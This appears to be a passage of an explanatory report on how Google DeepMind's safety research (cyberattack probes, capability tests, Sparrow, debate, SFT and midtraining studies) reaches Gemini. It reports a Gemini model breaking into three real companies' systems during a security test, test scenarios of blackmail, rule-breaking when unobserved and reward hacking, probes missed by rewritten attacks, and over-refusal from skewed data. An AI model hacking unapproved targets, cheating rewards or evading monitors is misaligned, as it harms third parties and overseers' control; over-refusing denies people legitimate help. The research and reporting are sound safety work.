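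Harmful requests are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose Gemini receives a million requests and 100 of them seek help with a cyberattack. A probe that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

Now suppose the system passes every flagged request to a language model, which confirms 90% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless requests.

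| | Attacks | Harmless requests | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the language model | 81 | 200 | 29% |

The second check removes 98% of the false alarms but adds nine missed attacks, and the language model processes only about 1% of the traffic. Real results would probably be worse, because the language model is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless question if the probe has already done so.

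This arithmetic explains why Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary use ten times as heavily as a missed attack in their overall error. They gave less weight to false alarms on harmless questions about security, which the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.71% of the time.

Their combined system, called a cascade, lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to the language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. It can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The researchers gave the share of requests sent to Flash at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. They warned that the margins of error overlapped, so the saving is much better established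 than the gain in accuracy.

The researchers acknowledged that their methods do little against people who adapt their attacks to the defence. The selected probe caught nearly all requests that used well-known disguises, but it missed many that an AI had newly rewritten to look innocent. Flash did better on the rewritten requests but still missed many.

### What Google has said about deploying probes

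Kramár and colleagues wrote that their findings had informed the successful deployment of probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini". They thanked Google's Gemini Introspection group for adding the probes to the production systems. Together with what Shah and Farquhar wrote about the production safeguards, these statements make the probes the best-documented case of DeepMind's safety research reaching Gemini's users.

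The statement is about the findings rather than a specific probe. The researchers didn't say which Gemini products have probes, which design Google installed, what threshold it chose or what happens after a probe raises a flag. The error rates in the table therefore can't be taken as those of the Gemini app.

Probes also came from outside DeepMind. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what a neural network represents. In 2025, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested them as a way to detect misuse with little compute, including in cascades. Google DeepMind made probes work on very long inputs and helped install them.

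### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, whose tests Shah and colleagues described as the broadest set yet published. Google ran the tests on the first Gemini models, Gemini 1.5 and the open model Gemma 2.

Many of the cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. For Gemini 2.5, Google gave the model many attempts at each exercise and counted the exercise as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. This rule is sensible for a safety test because an attacker can also keep trying.

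The Frontier Safety Framework sets out how Google should respond to the results. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model reaches one of the levels for cyberattacks if its help could cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. Google also sets an early-warning threshold well below each level to allow time to prepare.

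The team saw no extreme risk in Gemini 1.5, and the consequences for that model were small. Shah and colleagues were still working out which safeguards each capability level should have.

Gemini 2.5 Pro provides better evidence that the tests matter. Most of Google's older cyber exercises were too easy or too hard to distinguish models well, so Google added 48 new ones covering skills that real attacks require. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hardest, which Google rated at the level of an experienced professional. That put the model past an early-warning threshold, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

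Seven months later, Google DeepMind published the paper on probes that detect requests for cyberattacks. The timing suggests the warning helped get the probes into production, and Shah and Farquhar said the framework had been particularly useful for introducing them. But nobody at Google has said that this warning led to the probes.

By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, the assessment drew on a wider range of research. Shah and Farquhar listed other Google teams' tests of harmful manipulation and cyberattack skills, along with their own team's tests of stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to work out facts about itself and its surroundings). In one stealth test, a model handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules if an overseer doesn't notice. The assessment also used the team's research on whether people can follow a model's written reasoning.

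These tests are therefore a documented use of safety research, though in decisions about Gemini rather than in its training. Their coverage has gaps. Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "likely" not reached a capability level for speeding up AI research, but Google had no dedicated test for that level and relied on a related one.

Google's ordinary release tests include question sets that it keeps from developers. Google cited a 2024 paper on safety evaluation by Laura Weidinger and colleagues as a source for these sets. Weidinger also helped write the Sparrow paper.

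### Hidden instructions and readable reasoning

Training Gemini to resist hidden instructions is the clearest case of published research describing a change to Gemini itself. Its use is documented, since Google named both the method and the paper by Shi and colleagues, *Lessons from defending Gemini against indirect prompt injections* (2025), for Gemini 2.5. But the research was about defending Gemini from the start, so it is poor evidence on whether more general safety research reaches products.

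The evidence is weaker for research on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Shah and Farquhar argued that monitoring this reasoning can be useful on hard tasks, because the model needs the written steps to solve them. Some researchers had dismissed the reasoning as an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its answer, but Shah and Farquhar argued that this is mostly a problem on easy tasks, which a model can solve without writing anything down. Their team also developed a way to analyse when developers can train on the reasoning without making it harder to read.

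Google follows a matching practice in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which says the company avoids training the model directly against the monitors that check its reasoning. The team's work may well have led to that decision, but several other organisations joined the team in publishing the case for keeping reasoning readable. Shah and Farquhar themselves described a tentative consensus across the industry, so a competitor with no access to their team could have adopted the same rule.

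### Sparrow's legacy, part by part

Hassabis told TIME in 2023 that the company had used what it learned from Sparrow, but he didn't name a product. Citations provide little more evidence of Sparrow's influence. The first Gemini report cites the Sparrow paper (Glaese et al.) only in connection with bias tests, and the Gemini 2.5 report doesn't cite it. The remaining way to look for that influence is to compare Sparrow's parts with Gemini's.

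Sparrow and Gemini both have written rules, but the lists differ. Both cover hateful language, harassment and medical advice. Sparrow's rules also barred legal and financial advice and claims to have a body or feelings, none of which appears among the six headings that Google published for Gemini 2.5. The full policies behind those headings may be closer to Sparrow's rules. Google describes the policies as its standard ones for generative AI, and it credits Constitutional AI for its method of correcting answers. LaMDA had a written list of safety objectives before Sparrow did, so the similarity between Sparrow and Gemini is weak evidence of where Gemini's rules came from.

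Gemini 2.5's critic is the closest match to Sparrow's rule model, because both evaluate answers against text that developers can change.

Sparrow's rule model, however, needed thousands of human labels, whereas a critic needs only instructions. Google did not cite a source for its critics. Sparrow may have influenced the use of separate grading criteria, but the critics look more like the AI feedback in Constitutional AI.

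Google still has people talk to Gemini to try to elicit harmful behaviour, but it hasn't said whether each person tries to make the model break one specific rule, as Sparrow's raters did.

The history of Google's automated attackers is better documented. Google cited *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, as a source for them, along with two later papers by other groups. Four of the 2022 paper's nine authors (John Aslanides, Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and Geoffrey Irving) also worked on Sparrow, whose developers likewise had a language model write provocative questions. The citation documents Google's use of research by some of Sparrow's developers, but not of the Sparrow paper.

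**Cited evidence.** Gemini can look for evidence online, as Sparrow did. According to Google, Gemini 2.0 was its first model family trained to call tools such as Google Search on its own and combine the results, with sources. Gemini 2.5 can also search again after reading the first results, so it can check one page against another, which Sparrow could not do.

Gemini uses search, as Sparrow did, but this is very weak evidence of influence. Google credited neither Sparrow nor GopherCite, the earlier DeepMind system that quoted its sources. LaMDA had used search before Sparrow, and Google hardly needed a research paper to think of connecting its search engine to a chatbot.

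For reinforcement learning, the first Gemini report cites Anthropic's work on human feedback, not Sparrow. DeepMind had already run the whole procedure on a large model with Sparrow, which may have given Google useful practice, but such experience rarely appears in a reference list.

On this evidence, Google could have built the safety training it describes for Gemini without Sparrow, by combining Anthropic's published methods, LaMDA's methods and Google's own content policies. Sparrow may still have influenced that training, because its developers could have passed on its lessons in meetings, code or advice.

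### What shared staff can show

At least 12 names from the Sparrow paper, about a third of its authors, also appear among the contributors to Gemini 2.5. They include Aslanides, Martin Chadwick, Ramona Comanescu, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu. A few of the other names are common enough that they could belong to different people.

This overlap shows that people who knew Sparrow's methods worked on Gemini, but not that they used those methods there. Google said more than 3,000 people contributed, and the list doesn't give their jobs, so a Sparrow author might have worked on image recognition or data storage. Readers also can't infer from an executive's name whether any particular method was used.

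The same test would also make Gemini a descendant of LaMDA, because Romal Thoppilan, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who all worked on LaMDA, are on the Gemini 2.5 list. Gemini may descend from both, but a list of names isn't enough to distinguish the two lines of descent.

Researchers also take their knowledge to other companies. Glaese, who was first author on the Sparrow paper, later helped write SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of factual knowledge that Google used to evaluate Gemini 2.5. Her work on SimpleQA doesn't show that OpenAI's models use Sparrow's reward formula.

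### Research with no public trace

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that lies will be easier to expose than to defend, so that training on the judge's decisions will reward honesty.

Early experiments were discouraging. In 2024, Shah and colleagues reported tests that used existing models without training them to debate. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate helped the judge much less than seeing that information directly, although in theory a good debate should help nearly as much. Weak judges who had the same information as the debaters did no better with a debate than without one. The tests also provided only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, which is necessary for debate to work on very capable systems.

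The researchers thought the debaters argued well and the judges were the weak point. They planned to train better judges first, then the debaters. By July 2026, most of the effort in this area went into debate experiments, but Shah and Farquhar said the work was still unpublished.

The team did publish theoretical progress on debate. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide the error in one of them, so that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find it. In a newer version of debate, the opponent instead estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The dishonest debater must then point to an unreasonable estimate, which is also hard for it because of the confusion it created. This work has no public link to Gemini's training.

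A related study is much closer to the work Gemini's raters do. In it, people checked facts in AI-written answers with help from an AI. Evidence the AI had found helped them a lot, but adding its reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and become less accurate. Google could apply this result directly to the screens its raters use, but it hasn't said whether it does.

Sparse autoencoders have a longer public record. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained to find recognisable features in the activations, such as a topic or a tone, without researchers specifying them in advance. The team developed two improved designs and checked in blinded studies that people could interpret the features as easily as before. It also released a full set of autoencoders for two sizes of Gemma 2 so that outside researchers could study those models.

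The team released another set for Gemma 3 even after Shah and Farquhar reported mostly negative results on practical tasks, but it put most of its effort into other methods, including probes. A probe detects only one kind of content, such as requests about cyberattacks, and needs labelled examples, but Google could still install it as a safeguard.

It is fairly easy to believe that Gemini's safeguards don't use sparse autoencoders, because the people who built the autoencoders have explained why they lost interest in them. The silence about debate is harder to interpret, because Google could be testing debate on Gemini without publishing the results.

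Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a way to predict when a model is making something up, by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies. Shah and colleagues said in 2024 that other teams at Google were taking the work forward, but they didn't name a product, so it can't quite be traced publicly to a shipped Gemini model.

### The grades

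| Research | Grade | Where it applies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Documented use | Around the model | Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed deployment |
| Dangerous-capability tests and the Frontier Safety Framework | Documented use | Release decisions and safeguards | Google reports results and its response to them |
| Training against hidden instructions | Documented use | Training | Google names the paper and the models |
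| Red teaming by language models | Documented use, with shared credit | Tests and training data | Google cites Perez and colleagues and two other groups |
| Keeping the chain of thought readable | Matching method | Training | Google avoids training Argon against its monitors |
| Sparrow's written rules | Matching method | Training and tests | Google credits Constitutional AI for its recipe |
| Sparrow's reward model for each rule | Matching method | Training | Gemini's critics grade against written criteria; no source named |
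| Sparrow's adversarial raters | Matching method | Tests and training data | Google uses people to find faults; no source named |
| Sparrow's cited evidence | Matching method | Training and tools | Gemini searches and uses sources; Sparrow not credited |
| Sparrow's reinforcement learning | Matching method | Training | Google cites Anthropic |
| Detecting invented answers from their variation | No public trace | Unknown | Other Google teams took it up; no product named |
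| Debate | No public trace | None known | Recent experiments unpublished |
| Sparse autoencoders | No public trace | None known | Mostly negative results on practical tasks |
| MONA | No public trace | None known | Published as research only |

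## Which stage of training gives Gemini its safety behaviour?

Reinforcement learning seems to add little to Gemini's measured safety. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in June 2026 that Gemini models scored about the same on safety tests with or without reinforcement learning, so most of the behaviour probably comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team published two other informal studies that month, one on why deleting bad SFT examples often fails and one on training a model to have chosen traits. All three are part of Deep Alignment, ASAT's attempt to get alignment research into production.

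### Gemini without reinforcement learning

For *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind researchers took copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. They trained these copies on Gemini's own SFT examples, with no further training, and compared them with the production models. The paper describes five kinds of test.

| Test | What the model had to do | What the researchers measured |
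|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Answer harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful | Unsafe answers and over-refusals |
| Alignment dilemmas | Choose what to do in a dilemma posed in one prompt | Wrong choices, and signs that the model knew it was in a test |
| Constraints under pressure (ODCV) | Reach a target when breaking a rule would help | Broken rules |
| Coding | Make a program faster, as timed by a script it could not edit | Cheating of any kind |
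| Real prompts | Answer 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers | Several unwanted behaviours, in both reasoning and answers |

The two versions' scores were "remarkably similar" across the tests. The team hadn't expected this and concluded that SFT was a good place to intervene, but warned that the finding might not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

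This result is surprising, because Google's own reports describe a lot of reinforcement learning and a rule reward had clearly reduced Sparrow's violations. Gemini's SFT examples may now be so good that they leave little bad behaviour for reinforcement learning to correct. Alternatively, Google's reinforcement learning may mostly improve other things, such as coding or tone.

The result on real prompts is less reliable than a sample of 50,000 would normally be, because language models did the grading and the researchers thought many of the flagged answers were false alarms. If a grader wrongly flagged 2% of good answers, a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of its answers would have about 2.1% flagged, and one that misbehaves twice as often would have about 2.2% flagged. Chance alone could produce a gap that small, even with 50,000 prompts.

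### What the comparison leaves open

One reader who commented on the study reasonably asked how the pretrained models had scored before any fine-tuning, which the team had not reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SFT version and the production version both give unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests. If the pretrained model gave them to 40%, most of the safety behaviour came from SFT, but if it gave them to 7%, most came from pretraining. In the text, the researchers credit the combination of pretraining and SFT, which their experiment supports, but their title credits SFT alone. A purely pretrained model is awkward to test, but prompting can make it usable, as it did for Sparrow's baseline.

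Another reader asked what the team meant by "SFT". The term could cover only the first set of example answers, or every stage in which a model learns by imitation. For instance, developers can give a model special instructions, collect its answers, and train a second model to answer that way without the instructions. A third reader asked whether the team's data and settings were exactly the same as those used for the production models.

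The boundary matters because language models write some of Gemini's SFT answers. If the model that wrote them had been trained with reinforcement learning, the new model could pick up the effects by imitation, and reinforcement learning would still be shaping Gemini's safety behaviour through an earlier model. The comparison can't rule this out, because both versions learned from the same answers.

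One commenter suggested that Google's post-training team might be "just bad at safety RL". That would explain the scores, but they would then reflect Google's training recipe rather than reinforcement learning in general. The same commenter pointed out that the tests might not detect what reinforcement learning changes. Each refusal or dilemma test used a single prompt, whereas Google had named worse behaviour in long conversations as a risk of Gemini 3 Pro. On balance, the study is good evidence about how Gemini 3 came to refuse harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about how it behaves over a long conversation or a day's work as an agent.

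### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If SFT causes a bad habit, the obvious remedy is to find the examples that display the habit and delete them. This often works surprisingly poorly, as Google DeepMind reported on 14 June. The researchers investigated why, using three traits that Gemini had after SFT and some other models lacked:

- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived test, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The score is how often it does.
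- **Doubt about the date.** The model summarises documents dated 2026. The score is how often it doubts that the year really is 2026, across 800 prompts.
- **Negative emotion.** A user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong. A grader rates the distress or frustration in its replies from 0 to 10.

The researchers considered seven explanations. Mild examples of a trait might slip past the filter and teach the stronger form. Even answers on unrelated subjects could carry hidden traces of the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. The pretraining data might have included a "Gemini" character that the model adopted whole, or the model might infer from the SFT answers what sort of assistant would write them. The SFT prompts might not cover the situation in the test, or they might be skewed in a way that produces odd behaviour whatever the answers. Finally, pretraining might have fixed the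 trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

To separate these, the researchers needed training data that did not produce the traits. They took it from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish their training data. They picked 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts at random and compared four sets of answers to them. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another. The researchers then trained copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, each on one of the four sets. Because the prompts were identical, any difference between the copies had to come from the model that wrote the answers, known as the teacher.

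| Trait | Trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers | Trained on Olmo's original answers | What seemed to cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Remained | Did not remain | The teacher's answers |
| Doubt about the date | Remained | Did not remain | The teacher's answers |
| Negative emotion | Fell | Fell by a similar amount | Something about Gemini's own SFT prompts or the answers to them, and partly pretraining |

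Scores also tended to follow the teacher when the teacher was Kimi or GLM, so the result wasn't a quirk of Olmo's answers. But the copies doubted the date less often than their teachers did, and blackmailed more often.

Pretraining had not made the blackmail or the doubt about the date permanent, since training on Olmo's answers removed both. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because it requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial state, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. A single "Gemini" character from pretraining is also unlikely to explain the three traits, because they responded differently to the same changes.

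A model might score well on blackmail because it is too weak to notice the opportunity, and Olmo itself almost never noticed it. However, the copy of Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other copies, and was the least likely to attempt blackmail when it did. Most of that copy's improvement therefore seems to be a real change in behaviour.

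### Dropping an example and replacing its answer

The researchers next looked for the answers that passed on a trait. They found 540 prompts (5.4% of the total) where Gemini or Olmo's teachers had played a role, and 734 where one of them had mentioned a date.

Blackmail hardly changed when the 540 role-play prompts were dropped from the training on Gemini's answers, but it disappeared when the prompts stayed and Olmo's answers to them replaced Gemini's. Gemini's answers to those prompts were also enough to produce blackmail in a model that otherwise learned from Olmo's answers. Doubt about the date followed the same pattern with the 734 date prompts.

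A simple calculation with invented weights shows how dropping and replacing can have such different effects. Suppose a model's behaviour in role-play is a weighted average of what its training answers taught it. Each role-play answer has a weight of 1. Each of the other 9,460 answers has a weight of 0.02, because a teacher's general manner carries over a little, for a total weight of about 189.

| Training answers | Weight from Gemini | Weight from Olmo | Gemini's share |
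|---|---|---|---|
| All from Gemini | 729 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini, role-play prompts dropped | 189 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini, 540 random answers replaced | 690 | 39 | 95% |
| Gemini, role-play answers replaced | 189 | 540 | 26% |
| Olmo, role-play answers from Gemini | 540 | 189 | 74% |

Dropping the role-play prompts removes most of the evidence about how to behave in role-play, but all the remaining data still comes from Gemini, so the model handles role-play in the only way it has learned to behave. Replacing the answers gives it 540 direct examples of another way to behave in role-play.

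The weighted average is too simple to predict blackmail. In one run, the researchers used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that had drawn a refusal, all from the WildGuardMix collection, and Olmo's for the rest. If those prompts involved no role-play, the formula would put Gemini's share at 0.2%, yet blackmail increased. Nearly every change the researchers tried affected blackmail, whereas doubt about the date changed roughly as the proportion of Gemini answers would predict. The researchers could not say whether the remaining answers contained mild forms of the trait or whether the model was inferring a whole character from them.

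The researchers suspected that Gemini blackmails in this test because it readily plays roles and treats the contrived scenario as another role to play. If so, the score is weaker evidence of what Gemini would do with a real person's secrets. Someone using Gemini to handle a real company's email might still prefer a model that didn't take on the role of blackmailer.

The lesson for developers is to rewrite bad answers rather than delete them, and to choose the teacher carefully. Google's fine-tuning recipe already includes rewriting answers that break a policy, which is closer to replacement than to filtering. But these results were preliminary and came from 10,000 of Olmo's prompts. The researchers had not yet tried replacing answers to Gemini's own SFT prompts, where the effect might be smaller or larger.

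### Teaching Gemini 3 Flash chosen traits

The remaining study was about adding good behaviour. The team wanted principles that would guide Gemini in situations far from its training examples, so it adapted a method from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). Li's group, which included researchers at Anthropic, trained models on invented documents about how a model should behave, then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the content of those documents.

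Google DeepMind began with a short list of desirable traits for Gemini 3 Flash and produced two kinds of training material from it. The documents looked like pretraining data (Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers) and described a world in which Gemini has the traits. Training on them after pretraining and before SFT is known as midtraining. The other material was chats in which an assistant displays the traits, for use in SFT. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each chat in stages:

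1. It invented a situation in which one trait would matter and turned this into a user's message.
2. A review stage checked that the message was realistic and would really test the trait. If an ordinary answer was full of platitudes, the message might need more specific details.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered with the trait in its instructions, which also told it not to exaggerate or mention the list.
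4. In a separate conversation, it revised the answer to fit the trait better without making a show of it.
5. Automatic checks removed unrealistic, poor or repetitive examples.

The researchers then deleted the instructions, so that Gemini 3 Flash learned to behave this way without them.

The chats were single exchanges in which someone wanted difficult advice. The four tests were deliberately different. In one, Gemini played a therapist, and another model played a client who tried over many turns to get it to agree with the client's delusions. In another, an AI auditor had five turns to make Gemini act against a trait and could change tactics between turns. The other two gave Gemini tools and a reason to misuse them, such as a target it could reach by breaking a rule, or a threat to its autonomy.

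Training on the chats improved all four results, by amounts the team called mild to significant. Midtraining improved most of them and often added to the gains from the chats. Scores on coding and in comparisons of general answers stayed mostly the same. The team also tried a method that trains on pairs of good and rejected answers, but found it harder to keep stable and not worth the effort.

Before the team got the flat capability scores, midtraining often caused severe losses of ability, and many weeks passed without a good result. The team suspected that starting from a fine-tuned model was part of the problem, because midtraining could wipe out the basic chat skills SFT had taught. Starting from a pretrained model and doing SFT afterwards seemed to help.

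The invented chats also contained no tool use, and some versions of Gemini became worse at using tools. This could look like an improvement in safety, because a model that can no longer send emails can't send a harmful one, and it may give a false reason that a grader mistakes for a principled refusal. Mixing in Gemini's ordinary SFT examples reduced the problem.

In an early attempt to train Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the researchers wrote sensible examples of it doing so. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" Every example had paired an unclear request with a question, so the model could fit the data perfectly by always asking. Over-refusal can develop in the same way if the safety examples contain too few harmless requests.

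Nobody would notice such a fault by reading one example at a time, so the team had a language model read the examples in batches and list recurring patterns. The team then merged the lists and counted each pattern across a larger sample. Some examples opened by answering the user's point directly, and others by validating the user's feelings. The researchers suspected that the validating openings encouraged Gemini to accept delusions, so they deleted the examples containing them and retrained. The score on delusions didn't change, and the share of replies with validating openings fell only from 26% to 20%. Deleting the examples with direct openings reduced the share of replies with those openings from 52% to 41%. These small changes fit the earlier finding that a habit can persist after its most obvious examples are removed.

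Midtraining also showed that a model can describe a value without acting on it. The first midtrained versions named the chosen traits more often when researchers asked them about important values, but didn't reliably show those traits in conversation. A developer who tested only what Gemini says about its values would have thought the training had worked.

The gains are encouraging because the tests were so unlike the training chats. They are weaker evidence of which parts of the method are necessary, since the team didn't test most of its midtraining advice by removing one part at a time. The team also didn't put the trained models through further reinforcement learning, as the full production recipe would, so the study doesn't show whether the traits would survive it.

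### Before reinforcement learning begins

Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, is working on that problem. Its researchers study the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", meaning how well aligned a model is just before heavy reinforcement learning. They think long reinforcement learning for difficult tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, and that bad habits from that stage may be hard to remove later. This seems to conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning changed Gemini's scores very little. Both can be true if the harm appears mainly in long tasks, or if Gemini's training has not yet gone far enough to cause it.

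Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from July 2026, explains mathematically why the starting point might matter. Suppose a model chooses between several strategies. In each round, training changes the strength of its preference for a strategy in proportion to:

probability of the strategy × (its reward − the average reward)

When two strategies earn equal rewards, training increases the probability of the more likely one by more, so the gap between them grows. For instance, if the reward depends only on whether the code works, training could strengthen whichever motive the model already tended to have.

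Cheating is a harder case because it can earn a higher reward than honest work. Suppose honest work solves 80% of a model's tasks, for an average reward of 0.8, and cheating always earns 1. At the start, the model fails 80% of the time, works honestly 19% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, so its average reward is 0.162.

- Honest work: 0.19 × (0.8 − 0.162) = +0.121
- Cheating: 0.01 × (1 − 0.162) = +0.008

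The preference for honest work grows about 14 times as fast, even though cheating earns a higher reward. If, after much more training, the model works honestly 98% of the time and cheats the other 2%, the average reward is now 0.804.

- Honest work: 0.98 × (0.8 − 0.804) = −0.004
- Cheating: 0.02 × (1 − 0.804) = +0.004

Honest work now receives slightly less reward than average, so training begins to favour cheating. In this model, a good starting point delays the problem, but enough training always ends with the strategy that gets the most reward. Developers would still have to fix the reward. Geodesic stressed that such models don't prove that large language models learn this way.

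Some evidence from real models suggests that the effects of early training can last. Geodesic's *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that material about AI in the pretraining data affected how well aligned a model was, and that post-training weakened this effect but didn't erase it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* noted that this work had not tested whether such effects survive the reasoning training used for the most advanced models.

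### Three companies' systems in a test

In May 2026, shortly before the team published these studies, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had asked it to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The model had internet access, though it was not supposed to. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

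Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model had accessed websites "it thought were part of the test" and had stopped in all three cases, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. Google said the companies were not harmed and that it didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Irregular said it had fixed the faults on its side.

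Google's account of the model's motive is reasonable, since the model was doing the task it had been given. Its safety training may even have helped it stop. But that training had not made it check whether a target was real before guessing passwords. The mistake also resembles a problem ASAT had found in its own tests. Gemini can behave worse when it recognises an evaluation because, as Shah and Farquhar explained, it treats the exercise as a test of strategy. A model that mistakes a real website for a test might behave worse for the same reason.

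### Getting a result into Gemini's training

If the comparison holds up, a safety researcher who wants to change Gemini's ordinary behaviour needs influence over its SFT examples and the models that generate them. That depends partly on access. The people who maintain the examples also have to keep Gemini good at coding, translation and everything else, so they would want proof that new examples do no damage. The team's failed attempts with tools and clarifying questions show why.

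Midtraining is less convenient to change than post-training, but easier than pretraining. AI companies told Geodesic Research that they could adopt changes to midtraining more readily because changing pretraining means training a model from scratch.

If reinforcement learning adds little to Gemini's safety, Google could be training Gemini with a descendant of Sparrow's rule-based reward model today and it would make hardly any difference to users. Such a model would matter more if Google used it to select or correct the answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

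None of the June results is known to have shipped. The team wrote that it planned to intervene in SFT, and Shah and Farquhar presented the three studies in July as analysis of post-training. They did not claim that the results were in production, though they had claimed this for activation probes. Geodesic Research claimed that leading AI companies already use alignment pretraining techniques in production, but its example was Anthropic. There is therefore no public evidence that Gemini's training uses trait documents or replaces bad answers with a better teacher's, although the team tested both methods on copies of a model that Google had already released.
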